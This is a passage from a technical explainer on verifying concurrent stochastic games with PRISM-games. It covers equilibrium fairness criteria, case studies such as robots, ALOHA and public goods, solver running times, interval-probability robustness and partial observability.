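⟨⟨1:2:3⟩⟩(CE, SF)max=? ( R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] )

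selects a socially fair correlated equilibrium. NE and SW in the same positions stand for Nash equilibrium and social welfare. Any threshold still applies to the sum of the payoffs, so a formula can't require the gap to be below a given number.

In the channel game with three users, the criteria select different equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Payoffs | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, largest sum: one user transmits, two wait | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
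| Nash, smallest gap: each transmits with probability 0.29 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correlated, smallest gap: a lottery picks who transmits | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

If the users are limited to Nash equilibria, applying the fairness criterion lowers the transmitting user's payoff by 1/2 without raising anyone else's. With a lottery, the users can equalize their expected payoffs without reducing the sum.

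In the original intersection game, the fairest Nash equilibrium is worse for every car than the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. Car 1 always yields, car 2 yields with probability 0.86 and car 3 with probability 0.99, so most of the time all three cars wait. The payoffs are about (−9.3, −9.9, −9.3), compared with (5, −5, 5). The gap between the highest and lowest payoffs shrinks from 10 to 0.7, but even car 2, which had the lowest payoff before, loses almost 5. A mediator who tosses a coin to decide whether car 2 or the other two should proceed gives each car an expected payoff of 0.

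Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention another notion of fairness from earlier work, which is to maximise the lowest payoff. This criterion would rule out the equilibrium in which all three cars do worse, because the lowest payoff there is −9.9 instead of −5.

Social fairness also leaves ties. The second and third rows of the table are both correlated equilibria with a gap of 0, so the definition alone doesn't favour the lottery. The solvers allow lower-priority objectives, so the program can break ties consistently. An analyst who wants the lottery needs the sum of payoffs as the second objective.

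In a game with several steps, the program applies the criterion in each state to the rewards still to come. For example, two players choose among three options in each of two rounds. If they choose the same option, their rewards are (3, 1), (1, 3) or (1, 1), depending on the option. Otherwise they get nothing. Without a mediator, the program selects an equal split in the last round, which gives each player at most 1. It does the same in the first round, so each player gets at most 2 in total. Taking turns with the first two options would be just as equal and would give each player 4.

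### How the methods compare in practice

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built both extensions into PRISM-games and tested them on randomly generated one-shot games, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Type of game | Players | Actions each | Nash, largest sum | Correlated, largest sum | Correlated, smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 10 | 5.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
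| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 598.5 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Covariant | 8 | 3 | over 1,800 | 22.8 | over 1,800 |
| Covariant | 10 | 2 | over 1,800 | 1.2 | over 1,800 |

They also ran the methods on CSGs from four case studies, with a limit of two hours. The advantage of correlated equilibria was smaller there, and it varied widely:

| Case study | Players | Nash, largest sum | Correlated, largest sum |
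|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a channel | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Aloha | 4 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 |
| Power control in a mobile network | 2 | 564.5 | 177.9 |
| Public good, a game of shared investments | 3 | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Public good | 4 | 71.9 | 35.3 |

For Nash equilibria with two players, the fairness criterion adds almost no time, because the program lists all the equilibria anyway. It can add much more for correlated equilibria, as in a model of two investors where the time rose from 47.5 to 2,401.9 seconds.

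Much of this cost comes from how the program states the problem. It defines the highest and lowest payoffs with "if … then" constraints, such as "if player 1's payoff is at least as large as everyone else's, then it is the highest". The linear solver Gurobi doesn't accept these directly, so the program uses Z3, which is much slower at optimisation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues planned to encode the conditions for Gurobi with extra yes-or-no variables. But an ordinary linear program is enough:

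minimise h − l
subject to l ≤ uᵢ ≤ h for every player i,

together with the obedience constraints, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. Minimising h − l pushes h down to the highest payoff and l up to the lowest, so the program doesn't need the conditions at all.

In the Aloha study, users wanted to minimise the time until their messages got through, and the sum of their expected times differed by less than 2% between the equilibrium with the best sum and the fair correlated equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the best sum, the users sent in a fixed order, which favoured whoever went first. In the fair one, a random signal chose who would send next, and the users' expected times were equal.

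### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, unlike in the equilibria above, a leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower then chooses a best response to it. In chicken, a leader who commits to daring gets 7, because the follower's best response is to swerve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues named Stackelberg equilibria as future work for PRISM-games.

Several groups have since studied leader-follower (Stackelberg) play in stochastic games. In the model of *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the follower sees the leader's action in each step before choosing, so the moves are not simultaneous. Even so, value iteration can cycle instead of settling on an equilibrium. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) makes backward calculation possible by tracking every situation that the follower's responses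 could have produced, given the leader's past decision rules. Its algorithms come provably within ε of the leader's best value, and they outperformed earlier planning methods on five benchmark problems. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a different player to lead in each state.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games*, study turn-based games in which one player's gain is the other's loss at every step, but the leader is more patient than the follower. In one example, a reward keeps 90% of its value per step for the leader and only 10% for the follower. The leader gets 0 if the follower commits first, but about 6.6 if it commits first to a randomised strategy. If the leader also pays the follower 1/9 to cooperate, its result rises to about 8.9.

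Such payments can also make the problem easier to solve. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard without payments. With payments, it is no harder than solving an ordinary discounted game, provided the two discount factors aren't too close together. They tested their algorithm on random games and on PRISM-games benchmarks.

PRISM-games has also been extended to psychological games, the subject of a 2024 paper listed in its *Publications*. In these games, a player's payoff can depend on beliefs and expectations as well as on what the players do.

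## What have the case studies found, and how large a game can be checked?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran PRISM-games on models of robots, investors, online services and wireless networks. In several of them, a player could guarantee more when players moved simultaneously than when they took turns. Both sides also usually did better in the selected equilibrium than when each prepared for a hostile opponent. The largest models had more than 3 million states, but players rarely had a choice to make. The practical limit was much lower for models in which players had choices in almost every state.

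### Robots crossing a grid

Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the corner where the other started. In every step, both move one square towards their goals, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Obstacles push a robot into a neighbouring direction with probability 1/4, so a robot heading north-west goes north or west instead, each with probability 1/8. The robots crash if they land on the same square.

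The query for a guarantee is ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=? [ ¬crash U goal₁ ], in which the second robot does all it can to stop the first. The equilibrium query gives each robot the objective of arriving safely itself. These are the results without a deadline:

| Grid | Guaranteed for one robot | For each robot in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

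The equilibrium result holds for every grid of size 4 or more. On a 3 × 3 grid, the robots can't be certain of avoiding a crash. Whichever direction a robot first moves in, it lands on the centre square with probability at least 1/8, so the two crash there in the first step with probability at least 1/64. On a 4 × 4 grid, the robots can't reach the same square in the first step, and they can avoid each other after that.

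The robots' goals conflict when there is a deadline. On a 3 × 3 grid with only two steps, the only route short enough goes through the centre. A robot then arrives safely only if it moves diagonally twice and an obstacle diverts the other robot in the first step, which has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.14. A robot that turned aside would raise the other's chance to 0.49 but reduce its own to 0.02. Both therefore take the diagonal in equilibrium, although they crash more than half the time.

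With slightly more time on grids of odd size, one robot takes the diagonal in equilibrium and the other takes a longer route, and their chances of success differ. If both took the diagonal, either could improve its own chance by going round, even though it might run out of steps. If both went round, either could gain by switching to the free diagonal. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium with the same sum, and the tie-breaking rule gives the better result to the robot listed first in the query. On grids of even size, two robots on the diagonal swap places in the middle without landing on the same square, and the model doesn't count this as a crash.

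Published values for guarantees and equilibria can't always be compared directly. He and Parker reran the deadline queries in 2026 and, for a 12 × 12 grid with a deadline of 12 steps, list a guarantee of 0.52 for one robot and an equilibrium sum of 0.49 for both. The two figures can't belong to the same game, because an equilibrium gives each robot at least its guaranteed value. The runs probably used different obstacle probabilities. The case study sets this probability to 0.25, but the example command that Kwiatkowska and colleagues published with their models sets it to 0.1.

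### Investors who can't see each other's decisions

In the futures market, two investors decide each month whether to invest, while the market decides whom to bar. The market can't bar an investor in the first month or in two consecutive months. If both investors cash in their shares in the same month, their profits fall.

Over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33 when the players move simultaneously, but only 3.75 when they take turns.

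Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute the gain to what the rival knows. The first investor's guarantee has to hold even if the rival tries to spoil the profit by cashing in at the same time. The rival can make sure this happens if the players take turns, but if they move simultaneously, the rival has to guess, and the first investor randomises to make guessing harder.

Two variants support this explanation. If the second investor joins the first in a coalition that maximises the first investor's profit, the turn-based and simultaneous models give the same result. The second investor only has to avoid investing at the same time as the first, and hiding decisions from it would achieve nothing. If the coalition maximises the investors' combined profit, simultaneous moves help the investors again. The market can work out when one of them should invest, but not which one will, so it may bar the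 wrong investor.

In He and Parker's rerun, the first investor's guarantee rises from 4.58 over 6 months to 4.80 over 12 months and 4.85 over 24 months, and is still 4.85 over 36 and 48 months.

For the equilibrium queries, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replaced the hostile market with one that bars each investor at random. In some runs they also gave the investors different profit models, so that one gained by cashing in early and the other by waiting. In equilibrium, the first investor invests as soon as possible. The other waits until the shares become more likely to fail or until the second-to-last month, which leaves one more chance to invest if the market bars it. Both earn more when they have more time and the market bars investors less often. These profits aren't comparable with the guarantee of 4.33, because the market is now a random process rather than an opponent.

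### Unpaid services

The trust network has three service providers and a user who may not pay. Each provider keeps a trust score for the user, which determines whether it accepts a request and what price it charges. Providers lower the score when the user fails to pay and share this information with one another. In the concurrent model, the user can deal with all three providers at once, whereas in an earlier turn-based model the user had to finish each transaction before starting the next.

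The user can then obtain more services without paying, because several providers accept requests before any of them can warn the others. For example, if each provider blocked anyone who had ever failed to pay, a user could get three free services by approaching three providers at once, but only one by approaching them in turn. In the actual model, harsher penalties reduce the number of unpaid services. The penalties range from lowering the trust score by 1 to resetting it to 0.

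This study also had to work around the rule that gives an infinite reward to plays that never reach the target. Under an Rmax query, the user's best strategy would be never to request anything, because the game would then never finish. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore made the rewards negative and used Rmin, so that an infinite total is the worst result for the user.

### Defending against an attacker

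Guarantees are a natural choice when the other side is an attacker. In He and Parker's rerun of the intrusion-detection game described earlier, the defender can limit the expected damage to 14.58 over 25 rounds, 29.99 over 50 and 60.80 over 100, so each extra round adds about 0.62. The units come from the model's damage table, so the numbers are useful for comparing policies but don't predict losses in a real network.

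In the jamming study, a radio user and an attacker each choose one of several channels in every time slot. With four channels, the user can guarantee a probability of 0.84 that at least half its messages get through over 6 slots, and 0.77 over 12. He and Parker list the same results for six channels, but also the same number of states, 531 for 6 slots. The six-channel model of 2020 had 1,061 states, so the rerun probably checked the four-channel model twice.

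### Sharing a channel

ALOHA is a protocol for sending packets over a shared channel. A user who sends alone in a time slot succeeds with probability q, and the probability falls when several users send at once. After a failure, a user waits a random number of slots before trying again. The range of possible waits doubles with each further failure, up to a limit.

In the main study, user 1 faces a coalition of users 2 and 3, and each side wants to send all its packets before a deadline. The sides cooperate by sending in different slots. This is easier when the deadline is late or q is high, because few packets then need a second attempt. Cooperation can also break down during play. In a version with two users, one lets the other send first, but if that attempt fails and time is short, both send in the next slot.

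For a deadline of 8 slots and a backoff limit of 2, He and Parker report that the coalition can guarantee success with probability 0.94 even if user 1 tries to interfere. At equilibrium, the coalition's and user 1's success probabilities sum to 1.98. Since user 1's can't exceed 1, the coalition's must be at least 0.98. If both runs used the same value of q, cooperation cuts the coalition's risk of missing the deadline from 6% to at most 2%.

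When the users want to minimise their expected sending times, the coalition lets user 1 go first. If user 1 fails but can try again immediately, the coalition may wait once more. Otherwise it sends its own packets. Kwiatkowska and colleagues treated all three users as separate sides in their multi-player paper and found that the expected time for everyone to finish was shorter than with the coalition.

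One ALOHA query has a formula that doesn't match its description. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the query as the highest probability of reaching a state from which the users can send all their packets in time with probability 1. But the inner formula is ⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂,usr₃⟩⟩min≥2, and the description requires max≥2. With min, each side minimises its own probability of success, so the formula picks out states where packets arrive in time even if the users would prefer them not to.

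A related study gives three users limited energy. A message gets through with probability 0.95 if one user transmits, 0.75 if two do and 0.5 if all three do. With 10 units of energy per user and 25 steps, He and Parker report an equilibrium sum of 26.1 delivered messages. If each transmission uses one unit, the users could deliver at most 26.5 on average, by transmitting alone in 20 steps and in pairs in the other 5 (20 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.75). Requiring that nobody gains by deviating therefore lowers the total by only about 0.4 messages.

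### Investing in a public good

Kwiatkowska and colleagues' multi-player paper includes a public-good game in which three players each have €10 and can invest none, half or all of it. The game multiplies the total investment by a factor f and divides the result equally, so each euro a player invests returns €f/3 to that player.

With f = 2, a player who alone invests €5 loses €1.67, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest. If everybody invested everything, each would make a profit of €10, but a player could raise their own profit to €11.67 by investing only half. With f = 3, the paper lists two equilibria, one where everybody invests nothing and one where everybody invests everything, but every profile is an equilibrium because each euro invested brings its owner exactly one euro back. The welfare rule selects full investment, which gives each player a profit of €20.

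In the repeated version, the players start with €5 and can invest in each of three months. If players 2 and 3 form a coalition, they get back 2f/3 euros for each euro they invest, so investing is profitable for them when f exceeds 1.5. Player 1 benefits from their investments and has no reason to invest in the final month.

Player 1 may still invest earlier. With f = 2, a euro that player 1 invests in the second month returns €0.67 immediately and gives the coalition another €1.33. The coalition invests this in the final month, which brings player 1 another €0.89, for a total of €1.56. The study also found values of f at which the coalition holds back its own investments to make player 1 invest.

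Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that three players acting separately invest some money when f is between 2 and 3. With exact amounts of money, this can't be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Nobody would invest in the last month, because each euro invested would return less than a euro to the investor. Investing in the month before would then bring no later benefit, so nobody would invest then either, and the same argument applies back to the first month. The likely explanation is rounding, since the variables in a PRISM-games model take only finitely many values. For example, if the model rounds a return of €4.83 up to €5, a player who invests €5 loses nothing.

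### Sharing a secret

In the secret-sharing study, each of three agents holds one part of a secret and needs the other two parts to reconstruct it. In every round, each agent tosses a coin that lands on heads with probability α, and is supposed to send its part to the others if it gets heads. The agents then reveal their coins. If nobody has cheated but the agents can't reconstruct the secret, they start a new round with new parts. Each agent wants to learn the secret and prefers that the others don't.

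Earlier theoretical work gives a condition for cheating when the other two agents follow the protocol. A rational agent gains by withholding its part only if

(u₁α² + u₀(1 − α)²) / (α² + (1 − α)²) > u₃,

where u₁ is its payoff if it alone learns the secret, u₀ if nobody does and u₃ if everybody does. The weights α² and (1 − α)² are the probabilities that the other two coins both land on heads or both on tails. With the payoffs that Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose, the two sides of the condition are equal at α = 0.5. PRISM-games found that the agent starts to cheat at exactly this point, so here the calculation agrees with an independent result.

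The model checker was also used on cases this formula does not cover. If one of the other agents fails with probability 0.2, the rational agent cheats when α is at least 0.4. If the protocol stops after a fixed number of rounds, a rational agent may have a reason to cheat even at α = 0.3. If some of the other agents always follow the protocol, this incentive shrinks as the number of rounds grows and eventually disappears.

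### Comparing equilibrium play with preparing for hostility

To measure the benefit of equilibrium play, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the strategy that secures one side, C, its guaranteed value. They then hold this strategy fixed, calculate the lowest and highest results the other side, C′, could obtain for its own objective, and compare these results with the equilibrium values.

In the stag hunt, for example, player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 2 by staying out, and the coalition can then get anything from 0 to 4. The selected equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and the coalition 9, so both do better. In every case study, at least one side gained from equilibrium play. In all but one, neither side lost, and in that one the gains far outweighed the losses.

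Part of this result follows from the definitions, because an exact equilibrium can never give C less than its guaranteed value. The comparison can also exaggerate C's gain. It uses C's worst case, which a C′ pursuing its own objective may have no reason to bring about. It also leaves out worse equilibria, such as the one in the stag hunt with payoffs of 2 and 4, in which neither side gains anything over cautious play.

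The comparison shows how much cooperation is worth in these models if both sides follow the selected equilibrium. It isn't evidence of how real investors, network users or robots would behave, because the group built or adapted the models and chose the payoffs, and the studies didn't test the predictions against observed behaviour.

### Model sizes and running times

The main performance results date from 2020 and 2021, when Kwiatkowska and colleagues used a 2.1 GHz Xeon processor with 16 GB of memory for the program. These were some of the largest models they solved:

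| Model | Query | States | Average actions per side | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | guarantee | 3,334,681 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 69 |
| ALOHA | equilibrium | 3,334,681 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 47 |
| Futures market, 48 months | guarantee | 1,972,773 | 1.7 and 1.3 | 53 |
| Trust network | guarantee | 714,849 | 2.6 and 2.0 | 113 |
| Robots, 24 × 24 grid | guarantee | 330,626 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 13 |
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid | equilibrium | 65,026 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 55 |

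The ALOHA model is so large because users spend most of their time waiting. In most of its states, each side has only one action, so there is no real game to solve. When players had choices in almost every state, the largest models that could be checked within two hours had hundreds of thousands of states for guarantees and tens of thousands for equilibria. The program spends most of its time solving the one-shot games, and bimatrix games take much longer than matrix games.

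Adding more sides further reduces the size of game that can be checked. The largest game in the multi-player paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, an ALOHA model with four users and almost 1.5 million states, took 14 minutes to check. A four-user version of the energy-limited channel took an hour, although it had only 15,936 states and a limit of five steps.

Small changes to a model can push it beyond these limits. Each state in the robot model records both robots' positions, so the number of states grows roughly with the fourth power of the grid's width. Adding a third robot to the 24 × 24 grid would increase the number of states from about 330,000 to about 190 million.

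The most recent figures come from He and Parker, who ran ordinary CSGs in 2026 as a baseline for their method. They used a newer version of PRISM-games on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory.

| Model | Query | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, expected steps | guarantee | 25 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Futures market, 48 months | guarantee | 53 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Trust network, 104,897 states | guarantee | 13 minutes | 59 minutes |
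| Trust network, 714,849 states | guarantee | 113 minutes | 11 hours |
| Energy-limited channel, 33,886 states | equilibrium | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

Some models became faster and others much slower. For the larger trust network, most of the slowdown comes from value iteration, which needed 129 iterations in 2026 and only 30 in 2020. He and Parker did not try to find the largest solvable game, and none of their baseline models has more states than the largest one from 2020, so their figures give no evidence that the practical limits have risen.

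Faster hardware won't remove every limit, because some questions about equilibria are undecidable. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) explains that even for stopping games with ten players, it is undecidable whether some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within a given range. The paper gives an algorithm for an approximate version of the question, which allows either answer in borderline cases. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the game.

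## What if the probabilities are uncertain or the players cannot see the whole state?

The computations so far treat every transition probability as exact, although an analyst usually has only estimates. They also assume that players see the current state and remember the whole history, so that only the other players' current choices are hidden from them. If either assumption is false, the computed guarantee can be too high. A method by He and Parker handles uncertain probabilities by replacing them with intervals, and it works on large games. Games where players can't see the whole state are harder to handle, because many questions about them have no general algorithm.

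### Guarantees when probabilities lie in intervals

In an interval CSG, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and an imaginary player called nature picks values within these bounds. To check a guarantee, we treat nature as one of the opponents, so the coalition must secure its result whatever the opponents do and whatever the probabilities are within their bounds.

This adds one minimum to the ordinary recursion. If the coalition wants a large result, the matrix entry for state s and joint action (a, b) becomes

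z(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + min over p of ( sum over s′ of ( p(s′) × vₙ₋₁(s′) ) ),

where p ranges over the probability distributions that respect the bounds for that state and joint action. As before, vₙ(s) is the value of the resulting matrix game.

Suppose the sender and the jammer again choose between two channels, but a message on a free channel can now be lost for good. The analyst estimates that such a message arrives with probability 0.8, fails but can be sent again with probability 0.1, and is lost with probability 0.1. Each estimate may be off by 0.05. If both players pick the same channel, the sender can always try again.

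With one slot left, nature sets the probability of arrival to its lower bound of 0.75, and the sender guarantees half of that, 0.375, by tossing a coin. With two slots left, nature's problem for a free channel is:

| Next state | Value | Bounds | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| trying | 0.375 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 |
| delivered | 1 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.75 |

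The program finds this choice with a greedy method. It first gives each state its lower bound, which uses up 0.85 of the probability. It then distributes the remaining 0.15, starting with the worst state. It adds 0.10 to "lost", which brings that state to its upper bound, and the other 0.05 to "trying". The matrix entry is 0.10 × 0.375 + 0.75 = 0.7875 for different channels and 0.375 for the same channel. The sender tosses a coin again and guarantees the average, about 0.58, compared with 0.62 under the exact estimates. Without a deadline, the uncertainty lowers the guarantee from 0.89 to 0.83.

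He and Parker prove that the method is correct by turning the interval game into an ordinary CSG. After each joint action, they insert an extra state in which nature chooses the probabilities. Nature and the opponents have the same objective, so they can be treated as a single player, which makes the game two-player again. Nature can choose from infinitely many distributions, but the expected value is linear in the probabilities, so one of the finitely many corners of the allowed region is always a best choice. The program never has to build the extra states, because the greedy method finds nature's move directly.

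The value is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities before or after the players act. The robust value is therefore the lowest value of any ordinary CSG within the bounds. With a deadline, nature may choose different probabilities at different steps, so if the true probabilities are unknown but constant, the computed guarantee may be too low but never too high.

### What the intervals assume

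In He and Parker's interval model, nature chooses the transition probabilities independently for every state and joint action. This can be too pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects several transitions. Suppose a drone can take one of two routes, and an unknown wind helps it on one and hinders it on the other. It arrives with probability p on the first route and 1 − p on the second, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the drone picks its route by tossing a fair coin, it arrives with probability 0.5 whatever p is. In the interval model, nature can set both probabilities to 0.3, so the guarantee is only 0.3.

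They also require every transition to be either impossible or have a lower bound above 0. The same transitions are then possible whatever nature chooses, so the graph algorithms described earlier give the same answer for every choice. Without this condition, a tiny change in a bound could have a large effect. In the original game, where no message is lost for good, if a message on a free channel arrives with a probability between 0.001 and 0.8, the sender can be certain of delivering it eventually. If the lower bound were 0, nature could choose 0 and the message would never arrive.

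Forms of uncertainty other than intervals can also be tractable. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) allows any linear constraints on the probabilities, such as "a robot is at least as likely to slip left as right". It covers turn-based games between two players with opposite aims. These games have a value, and both players have optimal strategies that need no memory or randomisation.

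### Equilibria that survive every choice of probabilities

A robust Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile that is an equilibrium for every allowed choice of probabilities. A game may have no such profile even if every version of it with fixed probabilities has an equilibrium.

Suppose that a user chooses between two channels and nobody else affects the result. A message arrives with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 on channel A and between 0.6 and 0.8 on channel B. A user who knew the exact probabilities would pick the better channel. But if the user picks B knowing only the ranges, the true probabilities might be 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and switching would gain 0.1. If the user picks A, switching might gain 0.3. Even the best random mixture, which picks B with probability 3/4, leaves a possible gain of 0.075. He and Parker give a similar example with two players.

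The user can still guarantee 0.6 by picking B, and no strategy guarantees more. This guarantee concerns the worst result, while a robust equilibrium requires that no player could regret their strategy once the probabilities became known. The two notions can differ even when the players' interests are opposed, although He and Parker write that they coincide in that case. For example, if we add an opponent who wants the message to fail but has no choices to make, picking B still gives the best guarantee and there is still no robust equilibrium. The guarantees that the program computes don't depend on He and Parker's claim.

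To find robust equilibria, He and Parker make nature a third player who minimises the sum of the other two players' results. They illustrate the method with this one-shot game, where p is between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both play B, their payoffs sum to 1 + p, so nature minimises the sum by choosing p = 0.2, and they get 0.4 and 0.8. Neither can gain by switching to A, so this profile is an equilibrium of the three-player game. But if p were 0.4, player 2 would get 0.6 and could get 0.7 by switching. The profile is therefore not robust, because a value of p that doesn't minimise the sum can give one player more reason to switch.

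The program therefore treats the equilibria of the three-player game as candidates and tests each one. For each player i, it computes

largest gain = max over p and deviations d of ( uᵢ(d, p) − uᵢ(profile, p) ),

where uᵢ is player i's expected result and the other player's strategy stays fixed. The same probabilities p appear in both terms. For the profile in which both play B, player 2's gain from switching is 0.7 − (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.1. The program rejects this candidate. It keeps the profile in which both play A, because nature has no influence there and either player would lose by switching. From the candidates that remain, it selects one with the largest sum in nature's worst case.

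In a game with several steps, finding the largest gain means solving an interval MDP in which nature helps the deviating player. The version of this MDP in He and Parker's appendix is wrong because it adds up only the immediate differences in reward. It must also include the value of the next state. Suppose a player can move to a state that gives a reward of 5 in the next step instead of one that gives 1, and neither move gives an immediate reward. The true gain is 4, but the written construction gives 0. The software probably uses a different test. In one benchmark, every move counts as one step for a robot, so the written test could never find a gain, but the program reported that no robust equilibrium exists.

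### Running times and values with intervals

He and Parker tested the method on the case studies from the previous section. They widened every probability other than 0 and 1 by 0.01 in both directions, or by 1/257 for ALOHA, and compared the times with those for ordinary CSGs on the same computer:

| Model | Query | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | guarantee | 2,237,981 | 78 minutes | 71 minutes |
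| Trust network | guarantee | 104,897 | 59 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, expected steps | guarantee | 20,450 | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
| ALOHA with a deadline | equilibrium | 413,035 | 4 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | equilibrium | 20,450 | 9 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Energy-limited channel | equilibrium | 33,886 | 25 minutes | 115 minutes |

At worst, using probability intervals roughly doubled the time needed to compute guarantees. In the large ALOHA model, it reduced the time because the estimates converged after 327 iterations instead of 343. Computing equilibria with intervals takes much longer because the program has to test candidate equilibria in every state. For robots on an 8 × 8 grid where only one has a deadline, the time rose from 18 seconds to more than five hours.

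Small uncertainties can add up over a long play. On a 4 × 4 grid with four steps, the probability of safe arrival that one robot can guarantee falls from 0.81 to 0.77. On a 12 × 12 grid with 12 steps, it falls from 0.52 to 0.42, although no single probability is off by more than 0.01.

The published results for Rmin queries, in which a coalition tries to minimise a reward such as damage, cannot be worst cases. In the intrusion-detection game, the defender's guaranteed limit on damage over 100 rounds falls from 60.80 to 59.25 when the probabilities become uncertain. Nature could choose the original probabilities, so the worst case must be at least 60.80. All the other Rmin results also fall or stay the same to two decimal places. This is probably because nature minimised the reward in every query, which helps a coalition that wants it small. An analyst who needs a safe upper limit on such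 a reward should check that nature is maximising it.

### When a player cannot tell two states apart

Partial observation can lower a guarantee even if every probability is exact. Suppose that the jammer picks a channel before the first slot and must stay there. As in the original game, a message on the free channel arrives with probability 0.8. An ordinary CSG has one state for "A is jammed" and another for "B is jammed", and the model checker assumes that the sender knows which is the current one. A real sender may not. The sender can guarantee these probabilities of delivery:

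| What the sender knows | Within one slot | Within two slots |
|---|---|---|
| which channel is jammed | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| only its own earlier attempts | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| nothing, not even its earlier attempts | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the sender tosses a coin for the first slot and switches channels if the message fails. A failure on A doesn't prove that A is jammed, because messages also fail on a free channel one time in five. If the jammer chose by coin toss, the probability that A is jammed after a failure there is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/6, by Bayes' rule. Switching then succeeds with probability 5/6 × 0.8 = 2/3, so the total probability of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. A sender in the third row can't switch deliberately and has to toss a coin in both slots.

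The ordinary CSG gives the value in the first row, 0.96, which is too high for a sender who can't see the jammer. Giving the opponents too much information is less of a problem, since it can only make the coalition's guarantee too low. Coalitions with several members need extra care, because merging the members into one player also pools everything they see.

Hidden states make the computation much harder. The sender's best choice depends on its belief, the probability it assigns to each state, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. In a game with no step limit, a fixed amount of memory may not be enough to track them. Key problems are already undecidable for a single player in a partially observable MDP. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* recalls that when several players see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, it is undecidable whether a coalition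 can enforce a goal, even if every joint action has only one possible outcome. If the number of steps is fixed, a program could in principle check every possible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Parker wrote in 2023 that verification methods for partially observable MDPs had advanced steadily, but that there was much less work on stochastic games. Researchers have since made progress mainly by limiting either the players' memory or the number of players with hidden information.

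### Strategies with limited memory

A strategy with limited memory has a fixed number of memory states. It updates the memory after each observation and bases its next action on the memory and the observation. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and their co-authors show that such strategies are strictly more general than those that remember a fixed number of recent game states. For example, a robot with two memory states can remember whether an alarm has ever sounded, while one that remembers only the last ten game states would eventually forget.

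Checking PATL formulas is provably decidable when limited memory is combined with uncertain probabilities. If the coalition doesn't randomise and each probability may be off by at most ε, the problem lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Roughly, an algorithm can guess a strategy for the coalition but must then check that no response by the opponents and nature defeats it. The bound stays the same if the probabilities depend on a fixed number of unknown parameters, which may appear in several transitions. This covers the drone, whose two routes depend on the same wind. With an unlimited number of parameters, the upper bound is much higher.

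Gerlach and colleagues obtain the bounded-memory result mentioned earlier by expressing the question as polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. They can do this because a strategy with k memory states consists of finitely many unknown probabilities.

The answer holds only for the chosen amount of memory. If no strategy with two memory states reaches a threshold, one with three might. Finite memory can severely restrict even players who see everything. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) describes a game in which player 1 wants a high long-run average payoff and can guarantee almost 1/2, but almost nothing if player 1's memory is finite and the opponent can see its state. If the memory is private and may grow, the number of memory states needed for near-optimal play in any two-player zero-sum game grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

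A program can also search for a suitable memory automatically. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) presents Verena, a prototype for games in which a player must avoid unsafe states forever. Verena learns a set of memory values from short safe plays and records which states are compatible with each value. It then solves a game with full information in which the memory values replace the states. If the player can stay safe in that game, it can also stay safe in the original one. Verena can handle games with infinitely many states and actions, and it outperformed earlier tools on versions of its benchmarks with finitely many actions. The benchmarks include robot navigation and lander descent control.

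### One player with hidden information

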